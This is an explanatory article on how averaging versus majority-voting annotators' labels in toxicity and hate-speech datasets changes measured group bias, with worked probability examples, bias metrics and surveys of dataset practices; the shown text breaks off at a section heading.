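# Average or majority vote: how combining annotators' labels changes the bias measured in toxicity datasets

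## How several judgements of a post become one label

A toxicity dataset is a collection of online posts, each labelled to show whether people found it toxic. Developers use these datasets to train and test toxicity classifiers, the programs that score or flag comments for moderators. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) define toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation, and they call the judgement inherently subjective.

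Because people disagree about what fits that description, dataset builders usually collect judgements of each post from several annotators (some papers say raters, workers or labellers). A classifier normally needs a single label per post, so the builders combine the annotators' judgements using a procedure called an aggregation rule. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) names majority vote and averaging as the most common rules.

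Developers train the classifier to reproduce the combined label, and researchers use the same label as the correct answer, or ground truth, when they check whether the classifier treats demographic groups differently. Changing the rule for combining judgements can therefore change the measured bias even when the posts, the annotators and the classifier stay the same.

### Why several people judge each post

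A single rating reflects one person's mistakes as well as their opinion. The number of ratings to collect depends partly on budget. To choose a number, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) ran a pilot for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* in which 100 people rated 200 comments, with ten ratings per comment, on a five-point scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". For each comment, the researchers calculated the share of annotators who chose "Moderately toxic" or worse, and counted how many ratings it took for the running share to come within 10% of the share among all ten. Two ratings were enough for 37% of comments, and five were enough for 78%. Further ratings added little, so they chose five.

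In the full study, 17,280 participants rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and 85% of them drew some disagreement. That figure probably overstates how often people disagree about ordinary posts, because the researchers oversampled comments that had proved divisive in their pilots.

The effect of extra ratings depends on why annotators disagree. If a post has a correct label and annotators occasionally miss it, more ratings cancel out the mistakes, and averaging and voting favour the same label. But Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that disagreement over hate speech may reflect systematic differences of opinion between groups. In that case, more ratings do not bring the results of the two rules closer together. If 40% of a population considers a post toxic, a larger sample brings the average closer to 0.40 and makes a majority verdict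 of "non-toxic" more certain. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, accordingly treat labelling as a problem for social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision.

In some crowdsourcing tasks, the rule for combining answers can be checked against an outside reference. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) covers crowd ratings of political statements that professional fact-checkers had already assessed, and the mean of the crowd's ratings did better than the median or the most common answer. Toxicity has no equivalent reference, a problem Bhandari phrases as "whose truth is the ground truth".

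### Averages, votes and soft labels

In the simplest case, annotators vote yes or no on whether a post is toxic. If a toxic vote counts as 1 and a non-toxic vote as 0, the average label is the mean of the votes, which equals the share of annotators who called the post toxic. Bhandari gives the example of the Perspective API, a comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. If three out of ten annotators consider a text toxic, its training label is 0.3. (Bhandari distinguishes this probability from a mean, but with yes/no votes the two are the same number.) The average is exactly 0 or 1 only when the annotators were unanimous, and *Centering the Margins* (2023) uses this to pick out the comments in a Jigsaw dataset on which annotators differed.

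The majority label is the answer that most annotators gave. For the same ten votes it is "non-toxic", even though three people dissented. It is a hard label, meaning a single category with no record of disagreement; *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes the usual encoding as 0 or 1. Using the majority label assumes that the majority captures the view of the "average human annotator", an assumption that *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) spells out and tests.

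The two rules are closer relatives than their names suggest. With n annotators and votes y₁ to yₙ, the average label is

p = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

and the majority label is 1 when p is above ½ and 0 when p is below it. A majority vote on a yes/no question is thus the average label with a cut-off at one half, where a cut-off is the value above which a number counts as toxic. Other voting rules cut the same average somewhere else. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, simulate moderation teams under several rules, one of which removes a comment if any of five moderators flags it. That is a cut-off of zero. Anyone choosing between averaging and voting on yes/no ratings is really deciding whether to cut the average at all and, if so, where.

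The rule must also cover ties. If two of four annotators call a post toxic, the average is exactly 0.5, so the post is labelled toxic if the threshold is "at least half" and non-toxic if it is "more than half". An odd number of annotators prevents ties only for yes/no questions. In HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators choose between "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal", three people judge each post and may give three different answers. Dataset builders can then turn to an expert or recruit additional annotators. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) mentions the use of experts alongside majority vote, and *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) lists additional annotators among the ways of resolving disagreement. With more than two possible answers, the most common one may also get less than half the votes, though researchers in this area still call it the majority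 label.

Categories like HateXplain's also limit the choice of rule, since there is no obvious midpoint between "hate speech" and "normal". A soft label keeps the disagreement by recording the distribution of the annotators' answers, which developers can use as a target for training or scoring. In the HateXplain example in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), two votes for "hate speech" and one for "offensive" become 0.67 and 0.33, with 0 for "normal". For yes/no ratings a soft label holds the same information as the average, because a toxic share of 0.3 implies a non-toxic share of 0.7.

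### Ratings on a scale

Many annotators rate posts on a severity scale. Turning their ratings into a single yes/no label requires combining them and deciding which values count as toxic. The order of these two steps can change the label.

Kumar and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 4 and count 2 ("Moderately toxic") or more as toxic. If five annotators rate a post 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4, the mean is 2.2, so averaging first makes the post toxic. Labelling each rating toxic or non-toxic first gives three non-toxic votes and two toxic ones, so the majority vote makes the post non-toxic. The reverse happened with one tweet in their data, which was rated 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Its mean of 1.8 makes it non-toxic, but three of the five votes are toxic.

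| Rule | Ratings 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 | Ratings 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average label | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Rounded average | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 2 |
| Most common answer | 1 | 3 |
| Average first, then cut at 2 | toxic | non-toxic |
| Cut each rating at 2, then vote | non-toxic | toxic |

The mean depends on how far apart the ratings are, so two ratings of 4 outweigh three of 1. A vote taken after applying the threshold to each rating counts only which side of the threshold each one falls on. As the two posts show, neither averaging first nor applying the threshold first is consistently harsher.

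*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) uses two versions of the ground truth, the majority label and the rounded average, which is the average label rounded to the nearest point of the scale. Because the average is rounded before the cut-off is applied, the tweet above goes from 1.8 to 2 and is labelled toxic instead of non-toxic.

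If the number of annotators is odd, taking the median rating and then applying a cut-off gives the same label as applying the cut-off to each rating and then taking a majority vote. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) explains why, using the example of nine workers who judged search results on a four-level scale. The median is the fifth rating in sorted order, so it falls on the "relevant" side of a cut-off exactly when at least five of the nine ratings do. The same reasoning applies to toxicity ratings. Kumar and colleagues use the median for most of their analysis. They also tried the maximum, but found that a single outlier among five annotators often inflated it.

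Averaging ratings on a scale loses more information about how annotators disagreed than averaging yes/no answers does. Ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3 have the same mean, 2.2, as ratings of 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4, although the annotators nearly agree in the first set and split into two groups in the second. Soft labels distinguish the two sets because they keep the share of annotators who chose each rating.

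### Three meanings of "group"

Researchers studying bias in toxicity datasets use "group" for three sets of people, and a finding about one set is by itself only weak evidence about the others.

The target group is the demographic group that a post mentions or attacks. Borkan and colleagues had annotators label the genders, religions, ethnicities and other identities referred to in 450,000 comments. Much of the concern about bias is that classifiers confuse mentioning a group with attacking it. Usage varies here too. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) treats "vulnerable", "target" and "protected" groups as synonyms.

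The author group is the demographic group of the person who wrote the post. Datasets seldom record it, so researchers often infer it from dialect, which is an imperfect proxy for race. *How AI Fails* (2025) compares toxicity scores for posts in African American English and standard American English. It finds that benign posts in African American English are more likely to be wrongly flagged as toxic, whatever cut-off an operator applies to the scores.

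The annotator group is the demographic group of the people judging the post. Chen and Lee re-analysed removal judgements that Kumar and colleagues had collected, comparing answers to the same comments. After they adjusted for age, education and politics, the predicted probability of asking for removal was 0.33 for women and 0.30 for men. It was 0.39 for Asian, 0.35 for Black and 0.33 for Hispanic annotators, all higher than for White annotators. Women and Asian respondents asked for more removal without perceiving more toxicity, so the wording of the question also matters.

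A single experiment can involve more than one of these. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) trained one model on ratings from each of three annotator pools (control, LGBTQ and African-American), then tested each model for bias on comments containing specific identity terms. The training data differ by annotator group, while the bias scores are broken down by target group. Fleisig and colleagues combine the two groupings differently, by trying to predict how members of the target group would rate a post when they make up only a small share of the annotators.

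### How researchers measure bias

Six measures recur in work on this question. They differ in what they compare and in whether the aggregated label enters the calculation.

| Measure | Calculation | Does it need a ground truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap of predictions | Share of posts predicted toxic in one group, minus the share in another | No |
| False positive rate gap | Share of non-toxic posts predicted toxic in one group, minus the share in another | Yes, to identify the non-toxic posts |
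| Mean signed error | Mean of (model score − label) within a group | Yes; average and hard labels both work |
| Subgroup AUC | Chance that a toxic post outscores a non-toxic one, both from the group | Yes, as a yes/no label |
| BPSN AUC | Chance that a toxic post from outside the group outscores a non-toxic one from inside it | Yes, as a yes/no label |
| Correlation with one annotator group | Pearson correlation between model outputs and labels built from that group's ratings alone | Yes, a separate one for each group |

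Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe demographic parity as the requirement that a decision be independent of group membership. This definition does not use the true label, so a fixed set of predictions has the same parity gap whether the dataset's labels come from averaging or voting. The aggregation rule can change that gap only by changing the labels the classifier is trained on. Researchers also compute a parity gap for the labels themselves, which does depend on the rule. In Borkan and colleagues' dataset, for instance, 28% of comments that mention homosexuality are labelled toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

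Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity can rule out even a perfect predictor when the true rates differ between groups. Their alternative, equalized odds, requires groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so a classifier that reproduces its labels exactly always satisfies it. In toxicity datasets, however, whether a classifier reproduces the labels exactly depends on how the annotators' judgements were combined. For example, a classifier that flags exactly the posts whose average label is above 0.3 makes no mistakes if the labels use the same cut-off. If the labels are set by majority vote instead, every post with an average between 0.3 and 0.5 becomes a false positive, and the groups' false positive rates can differ if these posts are more common in one group. Some papers report an unsigned version of this gap. Garg and colleagues describe one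 that adds up the absolute differences between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, so it doesn't show which group is worse off.

Mean signed error shows the direction of a model's errors. A positive value means that the model's toxicity scores for a group's posts are, on average, higher than the posts' labels, and a negative value means that they are lower. Errors in opposite directions cancel within a group, so the value can be near zero even when predictions on individual posts are poor.

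The two AUC ("area under the curve") measures come from Borkan and colleagues and show how well a model ranks toxic posts above non-toxic ones. An AUC of 1 means that every toxic post in a comparison scores above every non-toxic one, and 0.5 is chance. BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") AUC compares toxic posts from outside the group, the background, with non-toxic posts from the group. An early version of Perspective's toxicity model shows why both measures are useful. On test sentences built from templates, its subgroup AUC for the word "homosexual" was 0.98, so among sentences containing the word it almost always ranked toxic ones higher. But its BPSN AUC was 0.43, so harmless sentences with the word scored higher than toxic sentences without it more often than not.

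Borkan and colleagues designed these measures to avoid choosing a cut-off for the model's scores, a choice that they say can drastically change results. The measures still require a cut-off for the labels, because each post must count as toxic or non-toxic before anyone can calculate an AUC. Borkan and colleagues state that they assume the labels are reliable. That assumption is easier to accept for template sentences, which are toxic or harmless by construction, than for real comments on which annotators split three to two.

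A different kind of bias measure compares how closely a model tracks each annotator group's opinions. Alipour and colleagues take the ratings from one demographic group, combine them into one label per post, and correlate those labels with the model's output. They measure bias as the difference between two groups' correlations, Δr = r(P, D₁) − r(P, D₂), where P is the model's predictions and D₁ and D₂ are the groups' labels. In one of their five datasets, GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated at 0.66 with White annotators' labels and at 0.41 with Black annotators' labels. The aggregation rule is applied within each group, which may have very few ratings per post. Correlation also ignores any constant shift in the scores. A model that scored every post 0.2 too high would correlate perfectly with the labels but have a mean signed error of 0.2.

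### An example in which the bias reverses

An invented example shows how much the rule for combining votes can change a result. Five annotators judge each post as toxic or non-toxic. Half the posts mention target group A, and the other half mention target group B. Every post about group A receives two toxic votes. Of the posts about group B, 30% receive five toxic votes and the rest receive none. A model gives every post a score of 0.35.

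| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the average labels | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Share of posts with a toxic majority label | 0% | 30% |
| Model score | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Mean signed error against average labels | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Mean signed error against majority labels | +0.35 | +0.05 |

Measured against average labels, the model slightly overestimates the toxicity of posts about group B and slightly underestimates it for posts about group A. Measured against majority labels, it overestimates toxicity for both groups, and the error is seven times as large for A as for B. The error for group B is the same in both cases because its annotators are unanimous, so both rules give every post the same label. The error for group A changes because 40% of annotators call each post toxic, and majority voting labels those posts 0 instead of 0.4.

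Other measures give different results on the same data. The parity gap of the predictions is zero under both rules, since all posts have the same score. The false positive rate gap is also zero against majority labels if an operator flags everything above 0.3. The model then flags every post, so its false positive rate is 100% in both groups, even though the wrongly flagged posts make up all of group A and only 70% of group B.

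A model trained on the average labels to minimise squared error would score every post at 0.35 if it could not tell any of them apart. If it could recognise which group a post mentions, and nothing else, the rule for combining labels would affect its predictions too. It would score B at 0.30 under either rule, but it would score A at 0.40 if trained on average labels and at 0 if trained on majority labels.

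## What the mathematics of averaging and voting implies for group gaps

Voting can change a gap between groups even when opinions are less lopsided than in the five-annotator example, and a simple probability model shows by how much. Suppose dataset builders draw a panel of annotators at random from a large pool to judge a post, and a share p of that pool would call the post toxic. Each panel member then votes "toxic" with probability p, independently of the others. The model works whether or not the post has a correct label.

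The average label depends on which annotators are drawn, but its expected value is p for a panel of any size. Averaging therefore leaves a gap between groups unchanged, apart from sampling noise. If p is 0.40 for every post about group A and 0.30 for every post about group B, the expected gap in average labels is 0.10.

With three annotators, a toxic majority requires either exactly two toxic votes, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or three, which has probability p³. The chance of a toxic majority label is the sum:

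M(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If three annotators label each item independently, and each marks it toxic with probability p, the chance of a toxic majority is 3p² − 2p³. When p is 0.40 for group A and 0.30 for group B, the chances are 0.352 and 0.216, so voting widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.136. When p is 0.20 for group A and 0.10 for group B, the chances are 0.104 and 0.028, so voting narrows the gap from 0.10 to 0.076.

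Both results follow from the slope of the curve, 6p(1 − p), which measures how much a small difference in p changes the chance of a toxic majority. One annotator's vote decides the outcome only when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), and adding this up over the three annotators gives the slope. The slope is above 1 when p is between about 0.21 and 0.79, so voting widens small gaps in that range, by up to half at p = 0.5. Outside that range, the other two annotators usually agree, so one vote rarely changes the outcome and small gaps shrink.

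However, these gaps shrink only when measured as differences. When p is 0.20 for group A and 0.10 for group B, a post about group A is twice as likely as one about group B to receive a toxic vote from any given annotator, but 3.7 times as likely to receive a toxic majority label. A researcher who reports ratios would find that voting had made the disparity worse.

### Larger panels

Adding annotators makes the curve steeper in the middle and flatter at the ends. Its maximum slope rises from 1.5 with three annotators to 1.9 with five and 2.7 with eleven. The range of p in which voting widens small gaps shrinks to 0.24–0.76 with five annotators and 0.29–0.71 with eleven. The table shows how voting changes three gaps that are each 0.10 in the average labels.

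| Values of p in the two groups | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 11 annotators | 101 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.150 | 0.186 | 0.266 | 0.688 |
| 0.40 and 0.30 | 0.136 | 0.154 | 0.168 | 0.021 |
| 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.076 | 0.049 | 0.011 | below 0.001 |

If each annotator has a 0.40 probability of labeling one group's posts toxic and a 0.30 probability for another group's, the gap in majority-vote labels grows until the panel has eleven members. It then shrinks because toxic majorities become rare in both groups. The gap keeps growing only when one probability is above 0.5 and the other is below it. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, for example, a large enough panel labels almost every post in the first group toxic and almost none in the second.

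Social psychologists knew this arithmetic from juries and committees. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, asked whether groups are more biased than their individual members. They measured one kind of bias as the difference between verdicts in two conditions, such as mock trials with an attractive and an unattractive defendant. If each faction's chance of prevailing equals its share of the group, group decisions reproduce individual rates exactly. Under majority rule, group rates instead follow an S-shaped curve as individual rates rise, and the effect is stronger in groups of eleven than in groups of three. Their everyday example is the election between Bush and Clinton, in which a 6% difference among voters became a 37% difference in the Electoral College. They concluded that there is no simple answer, because whether groups or individuals are more biased depends on the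 decision rule, the size of the group and where individual opinion starts.

### When posts within a group differ

So far every post in a group has had the same p. Real groups of posts mix harmless remarks, plain abuse and contested cases, and the mix affects majority labels even when the mean of p stays the same. For three annotators, the expected share of posts with a toxic majority is

M(m) + 3v(1 − 2m) − 2s

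where m is the mean of p across the group's posts, v is its variance, and s is its third central moment, which is positive when a few posts have a much higher p than the rest. If the spread is symmetrical, s is zero. More spread then means more toxic majorities when the mean is below one half, and fewer when it is above.

Suppose that half the posts about group B have p = 0 and half have p = 0.6, where p is the probability that an annotator labels the post toxic. The mean is 0.30, and three annotators will give 32.4% of these posts a toxic majority label, compared with 21.6% if every post had p = 0.30. If every post about group A has p = 0.35, group A has a higher average label than group B (0.35 against 0.30) but a lower share of toxic majorities (28.2% against 32.4%), so which group appears worse off depends on the rule used to combine labels.

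As panels grow, the share of toxic majority labels approaches the share of posts for which p is above one half. In this example, it falls towards zero for group A and rises towards 50% for group B. The gap in average labels is the difference between the groups in the average share of people who object to a post. With a large panel, the gap in majority labels is instead the difference in the share of posts that most people object to. Neither gap can be calculated from the other without knowing how p is distributed.

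### The claim that voting accumulates bias

In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) describe majority vote on small panels as "a bias accumulator rather than a filter" and use this conclusion to motivate a correction algorithm, FairCrowd.

Their analysis gives each post a true label and uses the one-coin model, in which an annotator votes for the true label with the same probability, called skill, whether that label is toxic or non-toxic. Skill can vary between annotators, posts and groups, and bias arises when annotators judge one group's posts less accurately than another's.

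The accumulation claim rests on an upper bound. Let Δ₁ to Δₙ be the parity gaps in the votes of n individual annotators, each taken without its sign. Singer and colleagues state that

parity gap of the majority label ≤ 0.4688 × (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) / √V

To find V, take each annotator's rate of toxic votes within a group, multiply it by one minus itself, and add up the results for all annotators. V is the smaller of the two groups' totals. The derivation uses the same reasoning as the slope above. A change in one annotator's rate affects the majority only when the other votes are evenly split, and a known theorem on sums of independent yes/no events limits how often that can happen. (The proof leaves one annotator out of V, which makes the bound somewhat looser for small panels.)

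If all n annotators share the same bias, the sum of their gaps grows in proportion to n and √V grows in proportion to √n, so the bound grows with √n until it reaches 1, the largest possible gap. An upper bound only limits how large the gap can be, although Singer and colleagues read its growth as growth in the bias itself. When the two groups' rates are 0.20 and 0.10, the bound rises from 0.27 with three annotators to 0.52 with eleven, while the actual gap falls from 0.076 to 0.011. With 41 annotators, the bound passes 1 and the actual gap is almost zero.

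Gaps do grow this way close to one half, where the slope of the majority curve is roughly √(2n/π). Small gaps there grow with the square root of the panel size, as the gap between 0.55 and 0.45 does at first. "Accumulator" therefore fairly describes voting on evenly contested posts, but it is wrong for posts that only a small minority finds toxic.

The proof of the bound also has a flaw. Singer and colleagues state the bound for votes that are independent given the group and the post's other features, but the proof treats votes as independent given the group alone, which ignores differences between posts. For example, every annotator calls 30% of posts toxic both in the group whose posts are split between p = 0 and p = 0.6 and in a group whose posts all have p = 0.30. Every individual gap is therefore zero, and so is the bound. But the share of posts that a majority of three annotators labels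 toxic differs by 0.108 between the groups, so voting can create a parity gap where no annotator has one.

### What the convergence simulation can show

Singer and colleagues illustrate their results with synthetic data in which half the posts in each group are truly toxic. They draw skill at random between 0.5 and 1 for one group and between 0.6 and 1 for the other. They report that majority vote amplifies bias with fewer than 15 annotators, and that the gap under majority vote approaches the gap in the true labels as panels grow from 3 to 40 annotators.

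This is a poor test of amplification because half of each group's posts are toxic. An annotator with skill s calls ½s + ½(1 − s) of a group's posts toxic, which is one half for any s, so no annotator has a parity gap to amplify. Mistakes in the two directions also cancel in the majority vote of an odd panel, so the true gap is exactly zero with 3, 5 or 15 annotators. Any gap measured at those sizes is sampling noise, which appears as a positive gap because the measure ignores sign.

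Panels with an even number of annotators behave differently because they can tie, and the paper's definition of majority vote counts ties as toxic. Less skilled panels tie more often, so the group with the less accurate annotators receives more toxic labels. At the skill levels in the simulation, the expected gap is about 0.020 with eight annotators, 0.016 with ten and 0.004 with twenty. This gap would disappear if a coin toss settled ties.

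Ties may also explain why Singer and colleagues found that the majority label's gap does not converge in a run where most annotators are wrong more often than right. Ties alone would keep the expected gap near 0.02 at all four even panel sizes they tried, up to 40 annotators. On much larger panels, nearly every label would be wrong, but reversing every label still leaves half of each group labeled toxic. The gap would therefore vanish, so a small parity gap is not evidence that the labels are accurate.

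### When voting recovers the true gap

The convergence theorem is better supported. Singer and colleagues build on an earlier result that the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of annotators, if the annotators are good enough. The parity gap of the majority labels must then approach that of the true labels. If toxic posts really are more common in one group, that difference remains, while the annotators' own bias disappears.

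Suppose a share g of the annotators have skill of at least ½ + ε on every post, and the rest may be wrong every time. The crowd is then "good enough" for the theorem when g exceeds 1/(1 + 2ε). If the competent annotators are right 70% of the time, they must make up more than 71% of the crowd; if they are right 60% of the time, more than 83%. These thresholds keep the crowd's average skill above one half even in the worst case. Bayesian aggregation, which weights annotators by their known accuracy, has a weaker requirement because it can reverse the votes of people who are reliably wrong.

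Majority voting can reduce a group gap caused by annotator error. Suppose 10% of posts in each of two groups are truly toxic, and annotators are right 90% of the time about one group and 70% of the time about the other. They would label 18% and 34% of posts toxic, so the average labels would show a gap of 0.16 although the true gap is zero. Majority voting reduces the gap to 0.15 with three annotators and 0.06 with eleven, whereas averaging more votes would leave the gap at 0.16.

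Averaging can also understate a real difference between groups. If 30% of one group's posts and 10% of the other's are truly toxic, and annotators are right 70% of the time about both, the average labels differ by only 0.08, because random errors pull both groups' averages towards one half. Majority labels differ by 0.11 with three annotators and 0.17 with eleven, closer to the true gap of 0.20. The case for voting is strong if posts have true labels and annotators are mostly right about them.

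### How biased labels change error rates

Unlike the parity gap of the labels, error rates also depend on which posts the model flags. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) worked out how far false positive and false negative rates can move when labels are wrong more often for one group.

Their subject is criminal justice, where prediction tools aim to identify people who will reoffend but the data record only who was arrested again. They assume in the main analysis that some reoffenders escape arrest and that nobody is arrested wrongly. Let α be the share of a group whose true label is positive but whose recorded label is negative. Let N and P be the shares recorded as negative and positive, FP the share recorded negative but predicted positive, and FN the share recorded positive but predicted negative. Then

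(FP − α)/(N − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ FP/(N − α)

FN/(P + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (FN + α)/(P + α)

Both rates are lowest if the model predicted every hidden positive correctly, since those apparent false alarms were correct, and highest if it missed them all. The bounds for one group do not depend on errors in the other, so the method also works when both groups have hidden positives.

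Fogliato and colleagues apply this to COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants among people who were not rearrested, and as low risk less often among those who were. One response was that these differences merely reflected unequal rearrest rates. The researchers therefore supposed that enough white reoffenders had escaped arrest to make the true reoffending rates equal, which requires α = 0.12 among white defendants. Under this assumption, the disparities grew for most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders between high and low scores.

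The gaps in false positive and false negative rates could not both have shrunk. White defendants had a false positive rate of 0.23 and a false negative rate of 0.48, so the false positive gap narrows only if COMPAS rated at most 23% of the hidden reoffenders high risk, and the false negative gap narrows only if it rated at least 52% of them high risk. Hidden reoffending also makes ranking measures uncertain. The AUC for white defendants was about 0.69 against recorded arrests, but it could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84 against true reoffending.

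The same bounds apply when a dataset builder changes the cut-off on average toxicity labels. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 relabels some non-toxic posts as toxic and never the reverse, which meets the formulas' requirement that labels change in only one direction. Suppose there are 100 posts about each of two groups, and ten in each set are toxic by majority vote. In each set, a classifier misses two of the ten toxic posts and wrongly flags nine of the other 90, so its false positive rate is 10% and its false negative rate is 20%.

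Suppose that five posts about group A have average labels between 0.3 and 0.5, and no posts about group B do. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 leaves group B's error rates unchanged. Group A's false positive rate could then be from 4.7% to 10.6%, and its false negative rate from 13% to 47%, depending on how many of the five posts the classifier flagged. A classifier that looked equally accurate for both groups may now favour either one. Unlike an unrecorded crime, the five posts have no hidden label that would show which cut-off was right.

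### Shared errors and the missing true label

The case for voting goes back to a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choose between two answers, and each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, and eventually almost infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why those conditions rarely all hold at once.

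Annotators who work alone can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same words, usually with the same instructions, and may share assumptions about how different groups speak. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, make the same point about jurors, who often respond to the same evidence instead of having separate access to the facts.

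Considering one post at a time, as the model with p does, can restore independence. Annotators may well be right about most posts, but some posts will mislead most annotators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a tension between independence and competence. As an analyst holds more of the shared circumstances fixed, independence becomes more plausible, but competence in every case becomes less plausible. A weaker theorem still holds if voters are competent more often than not. Majority votes by larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy levels off at the share of cases in which the evidence favors the right answer, plus half the share in which it favors neither answer.

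How voting changes a group gap depends on whether most annotators misread the group's posts. Suppose that annotators unfamiliar with a dialect misread some harmless posts written in it, so that 60% of the pool would call them toxic. The posts' average label is 0.60, but a majority vote labels them toxic 65% of the time with three annotators and 98% of the time with 101. If only 30% of the pool would call them toxic, a large enough vote would remove most of the bias. Voting therefore reduces a shared bias when fewer than half of the annotators are wrong about a post and amplifies it when more than half are. Recruiting more people from the same pool strengthens both effects.

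All of this assumes that the harmless posts really are harmless. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a book chapter also titled *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct answer the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems. This assumption is easy to accept when a jury decides whether a defendant committed a crime. Judgements of taste may have no correct answer, and philosophers dispute whether moral judgements do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a social convention can supply a correct answer, but only if the convention exists independently of the vote.

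If a dataset builder defines the true label as whatever most of the annotator pool would say, the average skill on every post is above one half by definition, except where opinion is evenly split. Singer and colleagues' convergence result then follows from the law of large numbers, but it shows only that a large sample reproduces the pool's majority opinion, not that the pool is right about any group's posts.

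The question put to annotators is often ambiguous. If toxicity means making "someone" want to leave a conversation, annotators need to know whether "someone" means a typical reader, most readers or a member of the group under discussion. The average label is the right measure for estimating what share of readers would object, and a majority vote distorts it. If the aim is to decide whether most readers would object, the majority label is correct, and a post with an average of 0.4 is non-toxic. If the target group's opinion is what matters, neither rule measures it unless the annotators belong to that group or share its views.

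## How published toxicity datasets combine their annotations

When builders of hate-speech datasets explain how they settled disagreements between annotators, the method they most often report is majority voting. *Web(er) of Hate* sorts 135 datasets by how their builders handled these disagreements. The datasets span 36 languages and have labels for hate speech, abuse, harassment and similar harms.

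| Method | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 48 |
| Additional annotators | 27 |
| Discarding the post | 9 |
| Meeting to agree on a label | 8 |
| Other | 12 |
| Not applicable | 16 |
| Not reported | 31 |

Some datasets use more than one method, so the counts add up to 151. Majority voting appears in 36% of all datasets and in 55% of the 88 whose builders described a method.

The survey's table has no row for averaging, because averaging doesn't resolve disagreements between annotators. Civil Comments, which Borkan and colleagues introduced, publishes averages but is listed under "not reported", and Measuring Hate Speech, which has a continuous score, is listed under "not applicable". The table therefore can't show how common averaging is. Bhandari counts averaging in a smaller table of 22 datasets, of which 12 use majority vote, three use averages, one requires consensus, one keeps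 individual labels, and five have no usable information.

The two surveys sometimes classify the same dataset differently. For a 2021 dataset that marks the toxic words within comments, Bhandari lists the method as averaging, while *Web(er) of Hate* lists it as majority vote. The documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, supports majority vote, since it describes the marked characters as those that a majority of annotators tagged.

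The larger survey began with a public catalogue of 124 papers and added the first three pages of results from Google Scholar searches in early 2025. It mostly covers public datasets and notes that companies' private ones may differ. It gives every dataset equal weight, whether it holds a few thousand posts or the 1.8 million in Civil Comments.

Small panels help explain why so many builders call in extra annotators. When builders assign each post to only part of their annotator pool, they most often use two people, who cannot produce a majority if they disagree. Because a third vote cannot overturn two that match, builders can ask a third person about only the disputed posts and get the same labels as a majority vote of three, provided the third person judges like the others.

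This procedure does change the averages, however. If each annotator has a 0.40 chance of calling one group's posts toxic and a 0.30 chance for another's, the expected averages are 0.384 and 0.272. The gap grows from 0.10 to 0.112 because when the first two annotators agree, no third annotator, who might have disagreed, labels the post.

### How the rating format and instructions affect the choice

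Bhandari argues that the format of the ratings generally limits how dataset builders can combine them. Categories are hard to average, so builders usually take a majority vote, while points on an ordered scale can be converted to numbers and averaged. In Bhandari's table, all 12 majority-vote datasets use categories, and the only dataset with a five-point scale uses averages.

Majority voting works poorly on rating scales because annotators spread their answers over neighbouring points. A vote counts ratings of 3 and 4 as disagreement, while an average treats them as nearly the same. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined four datasets with four- or five-point scales and found that, depending on the dataset, no answer received more than half the votes for 34% to 63% of posts. In the dataset with the 63% figure, which has about 5.5 annotators per tweet, all the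 annotators agreed on only 2% of tweets.

The constraint matters most when there are three or more categories with no clear order, and even then builders can publish soft labels.

Both surveys also connect the combining rule to the instructions that annotators receive, using a distinction from Paul Röttger and colleagues. Prescriptive instructions ask annotators to apply one definition consistently, so disagreement suggests a mistake or an unclear guideline, and a single label makes sense. Descriptive instructions ask for annotators' own opinions, and reducing those to one label discards what the builders set out to collect. Bhandari classifies the instructions as prescriptive in 11 of the 12 majority-vote datasets and in two of the three that use averages, so builders do not use averaging only for opinions.

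### Civil Comments: the share of annotators

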